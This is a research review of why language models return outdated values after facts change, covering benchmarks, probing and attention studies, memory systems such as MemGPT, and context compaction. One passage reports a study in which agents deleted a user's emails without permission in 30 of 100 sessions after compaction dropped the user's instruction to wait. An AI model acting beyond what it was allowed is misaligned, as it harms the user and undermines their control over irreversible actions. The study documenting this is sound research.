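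Guo and colleagues then raised the number to 256. Each of 36 scenarios had 384 exchanges about an item, such as a delivery route or a storage bin, whose identifier kept changing. GPT-4o gave a stale answer in 32 of the scenarios. It answered all 36 correctly when neutral text replaced the old identifiers, and also when the old identifiers belonged to a different record. The old identifiers therefore misled it only when they belonged to the record in question, and neither the length of the history nor the presence of many similar identifiers was enough to do so.

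GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34. These models could reason at length, but GPT-4o was limited to one sentence of reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. A perfect score on 36 questions is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 90%. Still, these results differ greatly from PI-LLM's, and few personal facts change 256 times.

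Newer models also did well when they had to act on the updates. In 24 scenarios, the model had to choose the best booking or schedule based on revised requirements. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option for 88 to 95 of 96 prompts containing the full history. Their other responses were missing or unusable, and none of the readable responses was wrong. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, was used only to check CICM's dialogues. It read 50 of them without seeing the answers and named the right current value every time, though each dialogue had at most four old values.

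Conversations with deliberate traps are harder. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* reports a best full-context score of 0.277 on StateMemBench, from the small model GPT-5.4 Nano.

### Updates that depend on one another

In most of these tests, each update gives the new value outright, so the last update contains the answer. Other updates give only a change to the existing value. If a user pushes a deadline back "by another week" for the third time, the model has to work out the new deadline from the original date and all three changes.

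*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested finding individual events and working out the current state on the same logs. Jev is a model that chooses an answer in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. It found individual events correctly in every test, in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. It did worse when asked for a user's current set of projects, which depended on all the updates. Errors began at two updates, and with 16 it was right 53% to 80% of the time. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 were an earlier state of the same user's projects.

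CICM has a much harder version for models that do reason. In one setting, a warehouse has 16 slots, each holding a numbered parcel. A line in the log might list slots S11, S01 and S07, meaning that the parcel in S11 moves to S01, the one in S01 moves to S07, and the one in S07 moves to S11. Only lines marked both "production" and "committed" take effect. After 2,048 such operations, the model has to say which parcel is in a particular slot, without tools. The other setting has the same structure but concerns software releases.

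GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its failures, Opus reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens before giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly from a resolved snapshot, which listed only the final contents of each slot. The logs were only 52,000 to 67,000 tokens long, depending on the model's tokenizer, so they fitted easily in the context window.

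In all 31 answers it completed, Opus traced the parcel backwards from the end of the log. In one failure that Guo and colleagues examined, it traced 210 moves correctly and then misread a single line. At that density, a full trace would take about 280 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.8% of the time would finish 280 moves without a mistake 57% of the time (0.998²⁸⁰), if its errors are independent. Opus got 18 of its 31 completed answers right, or 58%, so an error rate of about 0.2% per move would be enough to explain its result.

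Opus's other 13 wrong answers were all parcels that had been in the slot before, but this shouldn't count as evidence of stale answers in the usual sense. Over 2,048 operations, almost every one of the 16 parcels will have been in every slot, so a random guess would usually be an old occupant too.

Irrelevant operations may add to the difficulty of following a long chain of updates. In a pilot with four logs, Sol got none right from the full history. It got all four right when Guo and colleagues removed the operations that didn't affect the answer, and again when they marked those operations as cancelled but left them in the log, which kept the text long. A larger follow-up ended early when the researchers ran out of credit, but all 18 answers returned were correct. Sol could evidently follow a long chain when no other operations were in force, but it had more trouble picking out the relevant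 operations when others were.

In another variation, some operations are "pending" and take effect only if a later line confirms them, as when a user says they will move house if the landlord agrees and reports the landlord's answer weeks later. With 1,024-line logs, Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the same operations took effect at the same points but each line stated its own effect. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

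Keeping intermediate results in the context helps a model make updates that depend on earlier ones. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss computed a checksum through 196 tool calls, each relying on earlier results. It succeeded when its reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context, but its success rate fell sharply when the software removed that reasoning. Some services reject earlier reasoning as input, so the same model can keep track of a changing value on one service and lose it on another.

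The placement of such notes also matters. *Trace as State* (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, read a long text twice, with the reasoning from the first reading added for the second. The models generally did better when that reasoning came before the text than after it. A model reads from left to right, so notes at the front can affect how it processes everything that follows. This method requires a second pass through the whole history.

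### Which old value comes back

Studies differ on whether models that give stale answers tend to return the first value they saw or a recent one. Suppose a user's 5K best has gone from 27:12 to 26:30 to 25:50. An assistant that answers 26:30 is only slightly out of date, and the user may not notice, but one that answers 27:12 has apparently missed both improvements.

Guo and colleagues found that recent values dominate. These are the stale answers from Qwen2.5-7B in the test with one changing variable:

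| Old values | Errors that gave the most recent one | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 of 54 (100%) | 50% |
| 4 | 92 of 113 (81%) | 25% |
| 8 | 72 of 164 (44%) | 12.5% |

With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, each time answering with one of the two most recent old values. Chattaraj and Raj, by contrast, describe errors on latest-value questions as early values given in place of the latest one, especially in short streams. But two of their figures for streams with three values per category are hard to reconcile. The wrong answers had an average position of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end), which implies that most of them were the first value, yet only 14% reportedly were.

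The results probably differ partly because some tests give the model much more to track than others. In a 2026 workshop version of *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun describe errors that fall close to the current value when there are few updates, spread further back as updates accumulate, and eventually settle on the earliest values. Guo and colleagues asked about one variable with at most 64 old values in these tests, while PI-LLM's longest streams contain 46 × 400 = 18,400 pairs. This difference in load can't explain Chattaraj and Raj's results, in which errors moved from early values towards the middle as the streams grew. Guo and colleagues' test is the closest match for a personal fact that has changed a few times, and it suggests that a wrong answer is most likely to be the value just before the current one.

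That holds only if nobody brings up an old value again. In half of CICM's 1,200 dialogues, the user later says they are "still thinking about" an old choice when comparing options. In those dialogues, at least 94.5% of each model's stale answers (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) were the value the user had repeated.

That remark is ambiguous, since it could mean that the user has changed their mind back. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced it with a statement that the old choice was no longer current. Qwen's stale-answer rate on these dialogues fell from 84.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 19.0% to zero. In a separate comparison, moving the same statement closer to the question still raised Qwen's stale-answer rate from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave no stale answers in either position.

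## Why a model repeats an old value it can still read

When a model gives an outdated answer with the whole history in its context window, it may have lost the new value while processing the text, or it may still hold it and produce the old one anyway. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, whose internal numbers anyone can record and alter. Guo and colleagues did the most detailed work, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

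### The current value is still there

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for every token, and the model chooses its next token from the last layer's list. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover some piece of information from hidden states. The probe in this study takes the final-layer state h at the point where the answer begins and gives each possible value v the probability

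q(v) = exp(wᵥ · h + bᵥ) ÷ the sum of exp(wᵤ · h + bᵤ) over all possible values u

The weights w and b come from training on dialogues with known answers. There were 21 possible values. Guo and colleagues split the preference dialogues from their CICM benchmark into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four.

On the dialogues where the models gave a stale answer, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama. When the researchers retrained the probe with shuffled labels, so that each hidden state came with an arbitrary value, the figure was between 3.2% and 6.4%, close to the 4.8% (1 in 21) expected from guessing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed controls with random labels because a probe's score depends partly on what the probe can learn. The low scores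 with shuffled labels indicate that the original probe was using information in the hidden states.

Models can also encode the right information and still answer wrongly in simpler tasks. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) asked models to look up one entry in a long list of pairs. A probe on the best layer could locate the right entry almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly.

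A probe can show that information is available in a model, but it can't prove that the information affects the output, a distinction made in *What do your logits know?* (2026). The probe learned its own weights from hundreds of correct answers, and the model's output stage has different weights. The information was also somewhat weaker when the model failed. Adjusted for prompt length, the probe's score was about 7 points lower on stale answers than on correct ones in both models.

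The wording of the dialogues also makes the probe results harder to interpret. Of Qwen's 589 stale answers, 507 came from dialogues with the ambiguous remark that the user is "still thinking about" an old choice. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the probe on the clearer wording they tried later, so the results may partly reflect a model that retained the last explicit update but took the later remark as a new update.

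Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, tested eight models of up to 70 billion parameters on conversations in which users arrange services. After a user changed a detail, probes correctly identified the old value where the user had stated it 87% to 90% of the time, and the new value where the user had stated that 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe just before the model acted correctly identified which value was current only 48% to 58% of the time.

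The two probes read the model at different moments, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those for Qwen and Llama. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the question had already named the preference. In the service conversations, the model had not yet written the name of the detail it was about to fill in. When Dokme and Heck supplied that name in a related test, the share of values that a probe could recover rose from 18–31% to 62–94%. The probe in that test didn't have to separate old values from new ones, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't settle it. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing, because three of the larger models chose the current value for 76–82% of the items that the probe got wrong.

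### More attention to old values

Researchers call the parallel attention computations in each layer *attention heads*. For each head, let A_old be the total weight on statements of old values at the moment of answering, and A_current the weight on the statement of the current value. Then

old-value share = A_old ÷ (A_old + A_current)

If a head puts 12% of its attention on old values, 8% on the current one and 80% elsewhere, its old-value share is 60%.

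In Qwen, the average share was 19.4 percentage points higher for stale answers than for correct ones, after adjustment for prompt length (95% interval 17.9 to 21.0). The gap was widest in the late layers. In Llama, the gap was only 1.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.8), even though Llama gave slightly more stale answers than Qwen (634 versus 589). Perhaps only a few of Llama's roughly 1,000 heads matter and averaging hides their effect, but this measurement doesn't explain Llama's errors. Part of Qwen's gap may come from the dialogues themselves, since most of its failures occurred where the user had mentioned an old value again.

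Guo and colleagues also compared dialogues containing a conflicting update with dialogues of the same length without one. In all five models that had reliable comparison prompts, the update shifted attention towards the old value, even when the models answered correctly. So some shift towards old values appears to be normal, and a model can usually answer correctly despite it.

### Replacing parts of the model

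A difference in attention could be a side effect of whatever causes the wrong answer. Researchers can test for a cause by changing one part of the computation and seeing whether the answer changes.

An attention head computes each score by comparing two lists of numbers, a *query* from the current position and a *key* from an earlier one. It then passes on a third list from that earlier position, which papers call the value vector and this section calls the content vector. The key affects whether the head attends to a statement, and the content vector determines what the head gets from it.

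Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts in which one variable changes several times and Qwen gives an old value. For each, they made a matching prompt that Qwen answered correctly, with the same values in the same places but with the earlier lines assigning them to other variables. They then ran the failed prompt again while copying in one component from the successful run. If g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one, recovery is

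R = 100 × (g after copying − g in the failed run) ÷ (g in the successful run − g in the failed run)

A recovery of 100 restores the whole gap, and a negative one moves the model further towards the old value.

| Component copied from the successful run | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old statements | 49.2 |
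| Key of the current statement | −21.3 |
| Keys of all the statements | 11.1 |
| Query at the end of the prompt | 11.2 |

Copying the late hidden states was likely to help because they lie just before the answer. The result for the old statements' keys is more informative, because copying them from a run in which the old values belonged to other variables closed about half the gap by itself. Copying the current statement's key made the result worse, which suggests that the main problem was how well the old statements matched the question.

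A model also seems to use largely different attention heads to find a fact and to choose its latest version. The researchers ranked Qwen's heads by how much they contributed to copying a value stated once, and again by how strongly they attended to the latest of several values. The two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.02). This may be one reason a model can do well on tests that hide a single fact in a long text and still do badly when the fact is updated.

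Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads, few enough to test each one separately. The researchers used one set of examples to find the heads that promoted old values, then removed those heads and tested the model on another set. This corrected 38.4% of 73 stale answers. Removing random heads from the same layers corrected an average of 8.7%, with 95% of the random sets correcting between 0.8% and 29.9%.

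When Pythia gives a stale answer, one of its attention heads attends less to the current statement of the fact. Of the attention this head gave to all the statements of the fact, the current one received 75% when the model answered correctly and 40% when the answer was stale. The content vector favored the current value by almost the same amount in both cases (0.67 and 0.64), so the head could still pass on the right value but was attending more to the outdated statements.

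### Early repairs don't last

Guo and colleagues stopped Pythia's conversations at several points and asked the question there. Of the 121 conversations that ended in a stale answer, the model already favored the old value immediately after the update in only 39, and came to favor it in the other 82 as it processed later text. The probe's probability for the current value fell from 81% after the update to 35% at the end, so the information did fade in this very small model, though the probability stayed above the 22% that random labels could reach.

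They then replaced the current statement's key with the one it had in a successful run. This repair corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately, but 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first. The later turns mentioned the old value again, and the repair doesn't change that mention's key. The experiment can't separate the effect of that mention from the effect of the other text. The researchers also couldn't repeat the experiment on larger models, because those models made too few errors in this test (1 in 72 for Qwen2.5-7B).

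Dokme and Heck found a similar drift in larger models by hiding one statement at a time and measuring the effect on the model's preference between the two values. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new statement than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old statement. A model that gives the new value right after an update may therefore give the old one later, so testers should also ask for the value after more conversation.

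Changing the model's state in the final layer works better. When Guo and colleagues pushed that layer's hidden state towards the current value, the original errors persisted less often than after a random push of the same size, by 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. The same push in a middle layer did almost nothing. The experiment shows when the answer can still be changed, but it isn't a usable repair because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction.

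### Working out the change when the question arrives

The late timing fits two studies of how models follow objects as they move between boxes. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told models, for example, that box R contains a rabbit, box S contains a sock, and the contents are swapped, then asked what box R contains. A model could update its record as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original pairings and apply the swap as a redirection only when the question names a box.

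The evidence favors the redirection. Oh and Demberg copied hidden states between prompts with different answers. Copying them at the end of the swap sentence had a small effect, limited to the box in question, while copying them at the point of answering had a stronger effect for every box. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, against 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads directed attention to the place where the prompt first mentioned the sock.

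The Llama models also applied the swap at question time, but their heads carried the information mainly in the keys, whereas in Gemma both queries and keys mattered. Such differences may partly explain why a repair that works in one family does little in another. Oh and Demberg mainly tested a single swap, which is far simpler than the logs of dependent operations on which much stronger models failed.

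*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences in which objects are added, removed and moved. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box being asked about (guessing gives 50%), but probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%. The models evidently kept no running record of all the boxes and worked out only what they needed to answer the question.

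They also found a crude shortcut for removals. When told to remove the hat from box 0, the model marks the hat as removed without tying the mark to box 0. From this, Tang and colleagues predicted errors that the usual test doesn't reveal. If the hat was in box 3, it should stay there, but CodeLlama-13B left it out of box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%. When an object was removed and later put in another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in only 1%. Cancelling the mark inside CodeLlama-13B brought the object back in 66% of the failures where the removal named the wrong box, but in only 24% of those where the object was later put in another box, which also require the model to get the order of events right. A model faces much the same problem when a user cancels a gym membership and later joins another gym.

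These models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the results don't apply directly to today's leading systems, which can write down intermediate states as they go.

### A one-layer account

Guo and colleagues use a much simplified model to show how a value can remain available and still lose. It has one attention layer, and the probability that it returns a value equals the attention on the statement of that value. Suppose the current value has score s_c and each of k old values has score s_o. The *temperature* T sets how strongly differences in score affect the weights. The attention formula then gives the current value a share of

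p = exp(s_c/T) ÷ [exp(s_c/T) + k × exp(s_o/T)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_c/T), and writing Δ for the margin s_c − s_o, gives

p = 1 ÷ (1 + k × exp(−Δ/T))

With a margin of one unit and a temperature of 1, this is e/(e + k). Solving for the margin that produces a given share gives

Δ = T × [ln k + ln(p/(1 − p))]

For a share of 90%, the last term is ln 9, or about 2.20.

| Old values | Current value's share at a margin of 1 | Margin needed for a 90% share |
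|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.20 |
| 8 | 25% | 4.28 |
| 64 | 4% | 6.36 |

The current statement has the same score in every row of the middle column, so its share falls only because the number of old statements grows. Each doubling of that number raises the required margin by ln 2, or about 0.69. *Beyond Attention Masks* (2026) derives the same condition for models that generate images from reference pictures.

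Unrelated text takes attention away from the current and old values alike, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A model can also filter out irrelevant text after the attention step, as *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out. Extra statements that set new values are harder to filter out. This agrees with the finding that the number of old values did more harm than the length of the text.

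A later position doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions, which makes the score a sum of cosines that rises and falls with the distance between them. Suppose there is only one cosine, and it repeats every 10 tokens. If the current value is 1 token before the question and the old one is 5 tokens before it, their scores are cos 36° = 0.81 and cos 180° = −1, and the odds favor the current value by exp(1.81), or about 6 to 1. If both values are five tokens further back, the odds are 6 to 1 for the old value, although the order is the same. Real heads combine many cosines, and a model can learn other cues to order, so the example shows only that this design doesn't guarantee the later value a higher score.

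In the cosine example, either the early or the recent value can win, depending on the distances. The example therefore also gives little support to Chattaraj and Raj's conclusion that attention inherently protects early values at the expense of recent ones.

The one-layer account does not fully explain stale answers. With 64 old values and a margin of 1, the current value gets 4% of the attention, while each old value gets only 1.5%. The models in these experiments output their most probable answer, so a model that only copied values in this way would still be right. For a stale answer, either an old value has to outscore the current one, as happened in Pythia, or later layers have to turn the weakened signal into a wrong answer. Having more old values makes it more likely that at least one outscores the current value. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, this would happen 15%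 of the time with 8 old values and 73% with 64.

A model that only copies also can't produce a value that was never in the text, though Wang and Sun report such values at the heaviest loads. The formula shows why more revisions make selection harder, but it doesn't predict error rates.

### Redirecting attention

If misplaced attention causes stale answers, shifting attention to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues tested this in selected heads by adding β to the attention scores of the current value's tokens and subtracting β from those of the old values' tokens. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by exp(2β). The adaptive version uses the smallest β that reaches a target ratio for each prompt, up to a limit. For four of the five models it was applied to, the target was exp(4), or about 55 times as much attention on the current value as on the old ones.

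They used 240 dialogues to choose the attention heads and settings, then tested on the other 960. For comparison, they left attention unchanged and added a plain reminder of the current value just before the question.

| Model | Unmodified | Attention redirected | Reminder | Stale answers corrected by redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
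| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed β) | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

Redirection preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. Making the same change at random positions had almost no effect, and reversing the redirection lowered accuracy in every model. These results are the best evidence that attention to old values contributes to the errors. They include the Llama model in which average attention barely differed between right and wrong answers.

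The method barely worked in Qwen2.5-14B. For the models in the first five rows, the researchers picked heads by how much a small change in each would affect the answer. For the 14B model, they picked the heads whose attention differed most between failures and correct answers, and they used the same β for every prompt. The choice of heads or the fixed β may explain the weak result, so it is weak evidence about larger models. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method worked no better on the chosen heads than on random ones.

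The larger limitation is that a program finds the answer before the method shifts the model's attention. The program comes with the possible preferences, their values and the phrases that signal a change, along with a rule that "still thinking about" doesn't count as an update. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the program could answer the questions by itself. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

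A reminder needs no such access, though something still has to work out the current value. An external store could supply that value, but this may not be enough. Llama 3.1 8B got about a third of the answers wrong even when the correct value was stated just before the question, while the old values remained in its context.

### Training a model to suppress old values

*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes training the model to do the suppressing itself. Its system, SleepGate, is named after the idea that sleep weakens some memories and consolidates others. It works on the *key-value cache*, which stores the keys and content vectors of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

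SleepGate has three parts. A tagger gives each cache entry a signature for the fact it concerns, and flags an entry when a later one has a similar signature. A small network, the forgetting gate, then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1. A consolidation step merges related entries into a summary. The version Xie tested adds 5 × ln r to each entry's attention score and deletes nothing. An entry with r = 0.01 loses 23 units, which multiplies its weight by about one ten-billionth. This version also skips consolidation, so the experiments test only the suppression of attention scores.

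Xie trained a model with 793,000 parameters on artificial sequences in which one item's value changes repeatedly. With SleepGate, the model gave the latest of 10 values 97.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73.5% with 15 values and 16.5% with 30, and 62% of its answers in the 30-value case were old values. Without SleepGate, the same model scored at most 9%, but this comparison means little because that model had not learned the basic task of looking up a value. It scored only 8% even when the item had a single value and there was no old value to suppress.

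Xie attributes the collapse at 30 values partly to small amounts of attention leaking to each of the 29 old entries. But if the gate is working, 29 entries at one ten-billionth of their normal weight would still get a negligible share of attention. It is more likely that the gate gave some old entries high retention scores, which fits Xie's other explanation, that the signatures were too limited to distinguish so many similar entries. Signatures that are too similar could also cause the same wrong merges that occur in an external store, such as a new 10 km time suppressing a current 5 km time.

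## Letting the model page and rewrite its own notes

Most developers can change the text a model reads, but not how the model distributes its attention. If an assistant keeps a note of the user's best 5K time and updates it from 27:12 to 25:50, every later prompt can include the new time. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) has the model keep such notes itself.

### How MemGPT works

MemGPT's design copies *virtual memory* from operating systems. A computer has a small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk. The operating system moves blocks of data, called *pages*, between the two so programs can use more data than main memory holds. In MemGPT, the context window acts as main memory and outside databases act as the disk. The language model moves text between them by calling functions.

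The window has three parts. Fixed system instructions describe the memory and the functions. The *working context* is a block of limited size that holds key facts about the user, and the model can change it only through function calls. The third part is a queue of recent messages, function calls and their results. It begins with a summary of messages that have already left the queue.

Outside the window, *recall storage* automatically keeps every message, and *archival storage* holds any text the model saves there. The model can make calls to append or replace a line in the working context, or to search either store. Software checks each call, runs it and adds the result or an error message to the queue. The model can also request another turn immediately after a call, so it can search several times before replying.

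When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model that it will soon remove messages, so the model can save important facts. When the window is full, the software removes about half a window's worth of messages and summarizes them together with the previous summary. At roughly 50 tokens a message, GPT-4's original window of 8,192 tokens held about 140 messages. A million-token window would hold about 20,000, so the same design would now remove messages far less often.

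### A changed fact in MemGPT

Suppose the working context contains "5K best: 27:12" and the user mentions running 25:50. If the model detects the change, it calls the replace function, which leaves only the new time in the working context. The message with the old time remains in recall storage.

If the model later searches recall storage for 5K running times, the search can bring that message back. MemGPT adds the results to the end of the queue, so 27:12 may appear closer to the answer than the corrected note does. Guo and colleagues found that models often return to an old value after someone repeats it, so the model may well answer with 27:12, at least when the retrieved message carries no date.

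The model may also never call the replace function. At first this may do no harm, because the model can still use the message with 25:50 while it is in the queue. Once that message leaves the queue, the new time is in the window only if the summary includes it. The working context still gives 27:12, which looks like the answer, so the model is unlikely to search for a newer time.

Relying on the summary is also risky because MemGPT rewrites it each time the queue overflows. If each rewrite independently has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites.

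### What the MemGPT experiments measured

None of the experiments in *MemGPT* scores an answer about a fact that has changed. An update appears only in an example conversation.

The main conversational test used human-written chats of five sessions, with about a dozen messages per session. A language model wrote questions about details in the chats, such as where two people had lunch after surfing. With MemGPT, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 92.5%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 35.3% to 93.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 38.7% to 66.9%.

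But the models without MemGPT saw only a summary of the earlier sessions, while MemGPT could search all the messages. Five sessions come to about 60 messages, or 3,000 tokens by the paper's estimate, which would have fit in GPT-4's window. The test shows that searching the original messages beats reading a lossy summary, but it didn't compare either method with reading the full conversation. The judge also had instructions to be generous and accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the reference. That could make it unsuitable for testing updates, because the old and new values always share a topic.

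Another conversational test compared the assistant's opening messages with facts about the user. With GPT-4, MemGPT's openers scored 0.868 for similarity to the closest fact, compared with 0.800 for human-written openers.

The nested key-value test gave the model 140 pairs of long random identifiers, in which one pair's value could be another pair's key. The model had to keep looking up values until it reached one that was not a key. Packer and colleagues used up to four levels of nesting and 30 arrangements of the pairs. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 0% at one level, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0% by three. MemGPT with GPT-4 solved the task at every level because it could search again for each new key. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, MemGPT's accuracy began to fall at two levels because those models stopped searching too soon.

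Unlike in a revision chain, every pair in a chain of lookups remains valid, so the model never has to reject an old value. The tendency to stop early still matters for updates, because a model that searches for a 5K time and finds 27:12 first has no obvious reason to keep looking. Packer and colleagues also saw this tendency in a test on Wikipedia articles, where MemGPT often stopped before going through all the search results.

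### Evicting text and fetching it on demand

MemGPT removes text only when the window is full. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) argues for removing it earlier and fetching it back when it is needed. In 857 real sessions, most of which involved an *agent* (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) working for a programmer, 21.8% of the input tokens were waste, such as old tool results and descriptions of unused tools.

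Mason's system, Pichay, sits between the user's software and the model. It removes a tool result from the context window when the result is more than four user turns old and over 500 bytes long. For a file, it leaves a short marker with the file's name and size and a suggestion to read the file again if needed. If the model rereads the file, Pichay records a *page fault*, the operating-system term for a program needing data that isn't in main memory. It then keeps that file in the window for the rest of the session, unless the file changes.

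When Mason simulated 1.4 million removals on recorded sessions, only 0.0254%, or about 360, led to a fault, where the model asks for removed text again. The rate is probably higher in live use, because the recorded model still had the text in its window and had little reason to ask for it. In one live session of 681 turns, Pichay cut the context by up to 93%, but under the heaviest pressure it kept removing files that the model then needed again.

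Pichay handles changed files well, because reading a file again gives its current contents. But a user's best 5K time isn't stored in one place that gets updated. The old and new times are in separate messages, so fetching the first message again still returns 27:12.

The comparison with an operating system also fails when the system removes the wrong text. A program requests data by address, so the computer automatically detects when a page is missing. A language model doesn't request facts by address but answers from whatever text it has. If the message with 25:50 has been removed and a note with 27:12 remains, the model can answer 27:12 without triggering a fault. A system can therefore have a low fault rate and still give many stale answers.

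Pichay's markers reduce this risk for files because they show the model that something is missing. One model resumed a session after files had been removed from its context and decided to reread them first, without being told to. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a related option for developers, which clears old tool results by rule without writing a summary.

### Replacing the history with a summary

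*Compaction* replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, usually when the window is nearly full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the agent sends only the compacted text to the model from then on, so anything left out no longer reaches the model in that session. In MemGPT, by contrast, the original messages remain searchable.

*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why a better model can't repair the loss. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Since a summary discards information, two different histories can have the same one:

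C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose that H₁ contains the remark about 25:50, H₂ lacks it, and the summarizer turns both into "training for a 5K; best time 27:12". A model that reads only the summary has the same input in both cases, so it can't reliably answer 25:50 in one and 27:12 in the other. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the compacted text alone doesn't reveal the summarizer's errors, so the model also can't detect that anything went wrong.

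Losing a fact entirely is less dangerous than losing only its latest value. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 2,000 facts about drugs in Claude's context and compressed them to about one thirty-seventh of their length. Claude then answered 8 of 20 questions about them correctly and reported the fact missing for the other 12. It gave no wrong answers, though with only 20 questions the true error rate could be as high as 14%. Each fact had a single value, so losing it left a visible gap, whereas a summary that keeps 27:12 and omits the newer 25:50 gives no sign that anything is missing.

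The closest large experiment concerns instructions rather than changed facts. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied *side constraints*, instructions about how to do a task that continue to apply in later turns. A summarizer focused on the main task may give little weight to a side constraint, just as it may to a new running time mentioned in passing.

In one test, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. Before compaction, the agent didn't delete any emails without permission in 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary included the constraint in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was lost. Restating the constraint right after compaction reduced the number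 of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 such constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of them. For one tool-using agent, the better methods kept about 90% in histories of only 10,000 tokens, but retention fell as the histories grew while the summaries stayed about the same length. Many of the chat histories were joined from more than 100 unrelated conversations, which probably made those constraints harder to recognize as still relevant. But even among 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

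A better summarization prompt helped, but retention on the chat histories stayed below 40%. A separate program that collected the constraints and added them to the finished summary kept over 90% of them in all three settings. A similar program could protect personal facts, but it would also have to remove old values, or its list would contain both 27:12 and 25:50.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep recent turns word for word, which protects a new value if the user gave it recently. Developers can also write their own summarization prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a guide to its software for testing models, describes a setting that warns the model to save information before compaction, much as MemGPT does, but it is off by default. OpenAI encrypts the compacted history it returns, so developers can't see which 5K time survived and have to test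 the model's answers instead.

### ChatGPT's memory

Consumer assistants also rewrite their notes between conversations. ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, was a list of *saved memories*. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, ChatGPT wrote these memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember something. The list tended to go stale. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an example from OpenAI of two memories that could conflict, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". ChatGPT scored 58% in Wu and colleagues' pilot during this period.

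In April 2025, OpenAI added *dreaming*, a background process that draws on past chats to update what ChatGPT remembers, without the user having to ask. At first it supplemented the saved list, but the June 2026 version replaced the list as the main system. Some users can still switch back, according to OpenAI's FAQ *Memory in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI tested the three systems on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Arora (2026), in *ChatGPT can now remember better*, report most of the scores:

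| OpenAI's test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
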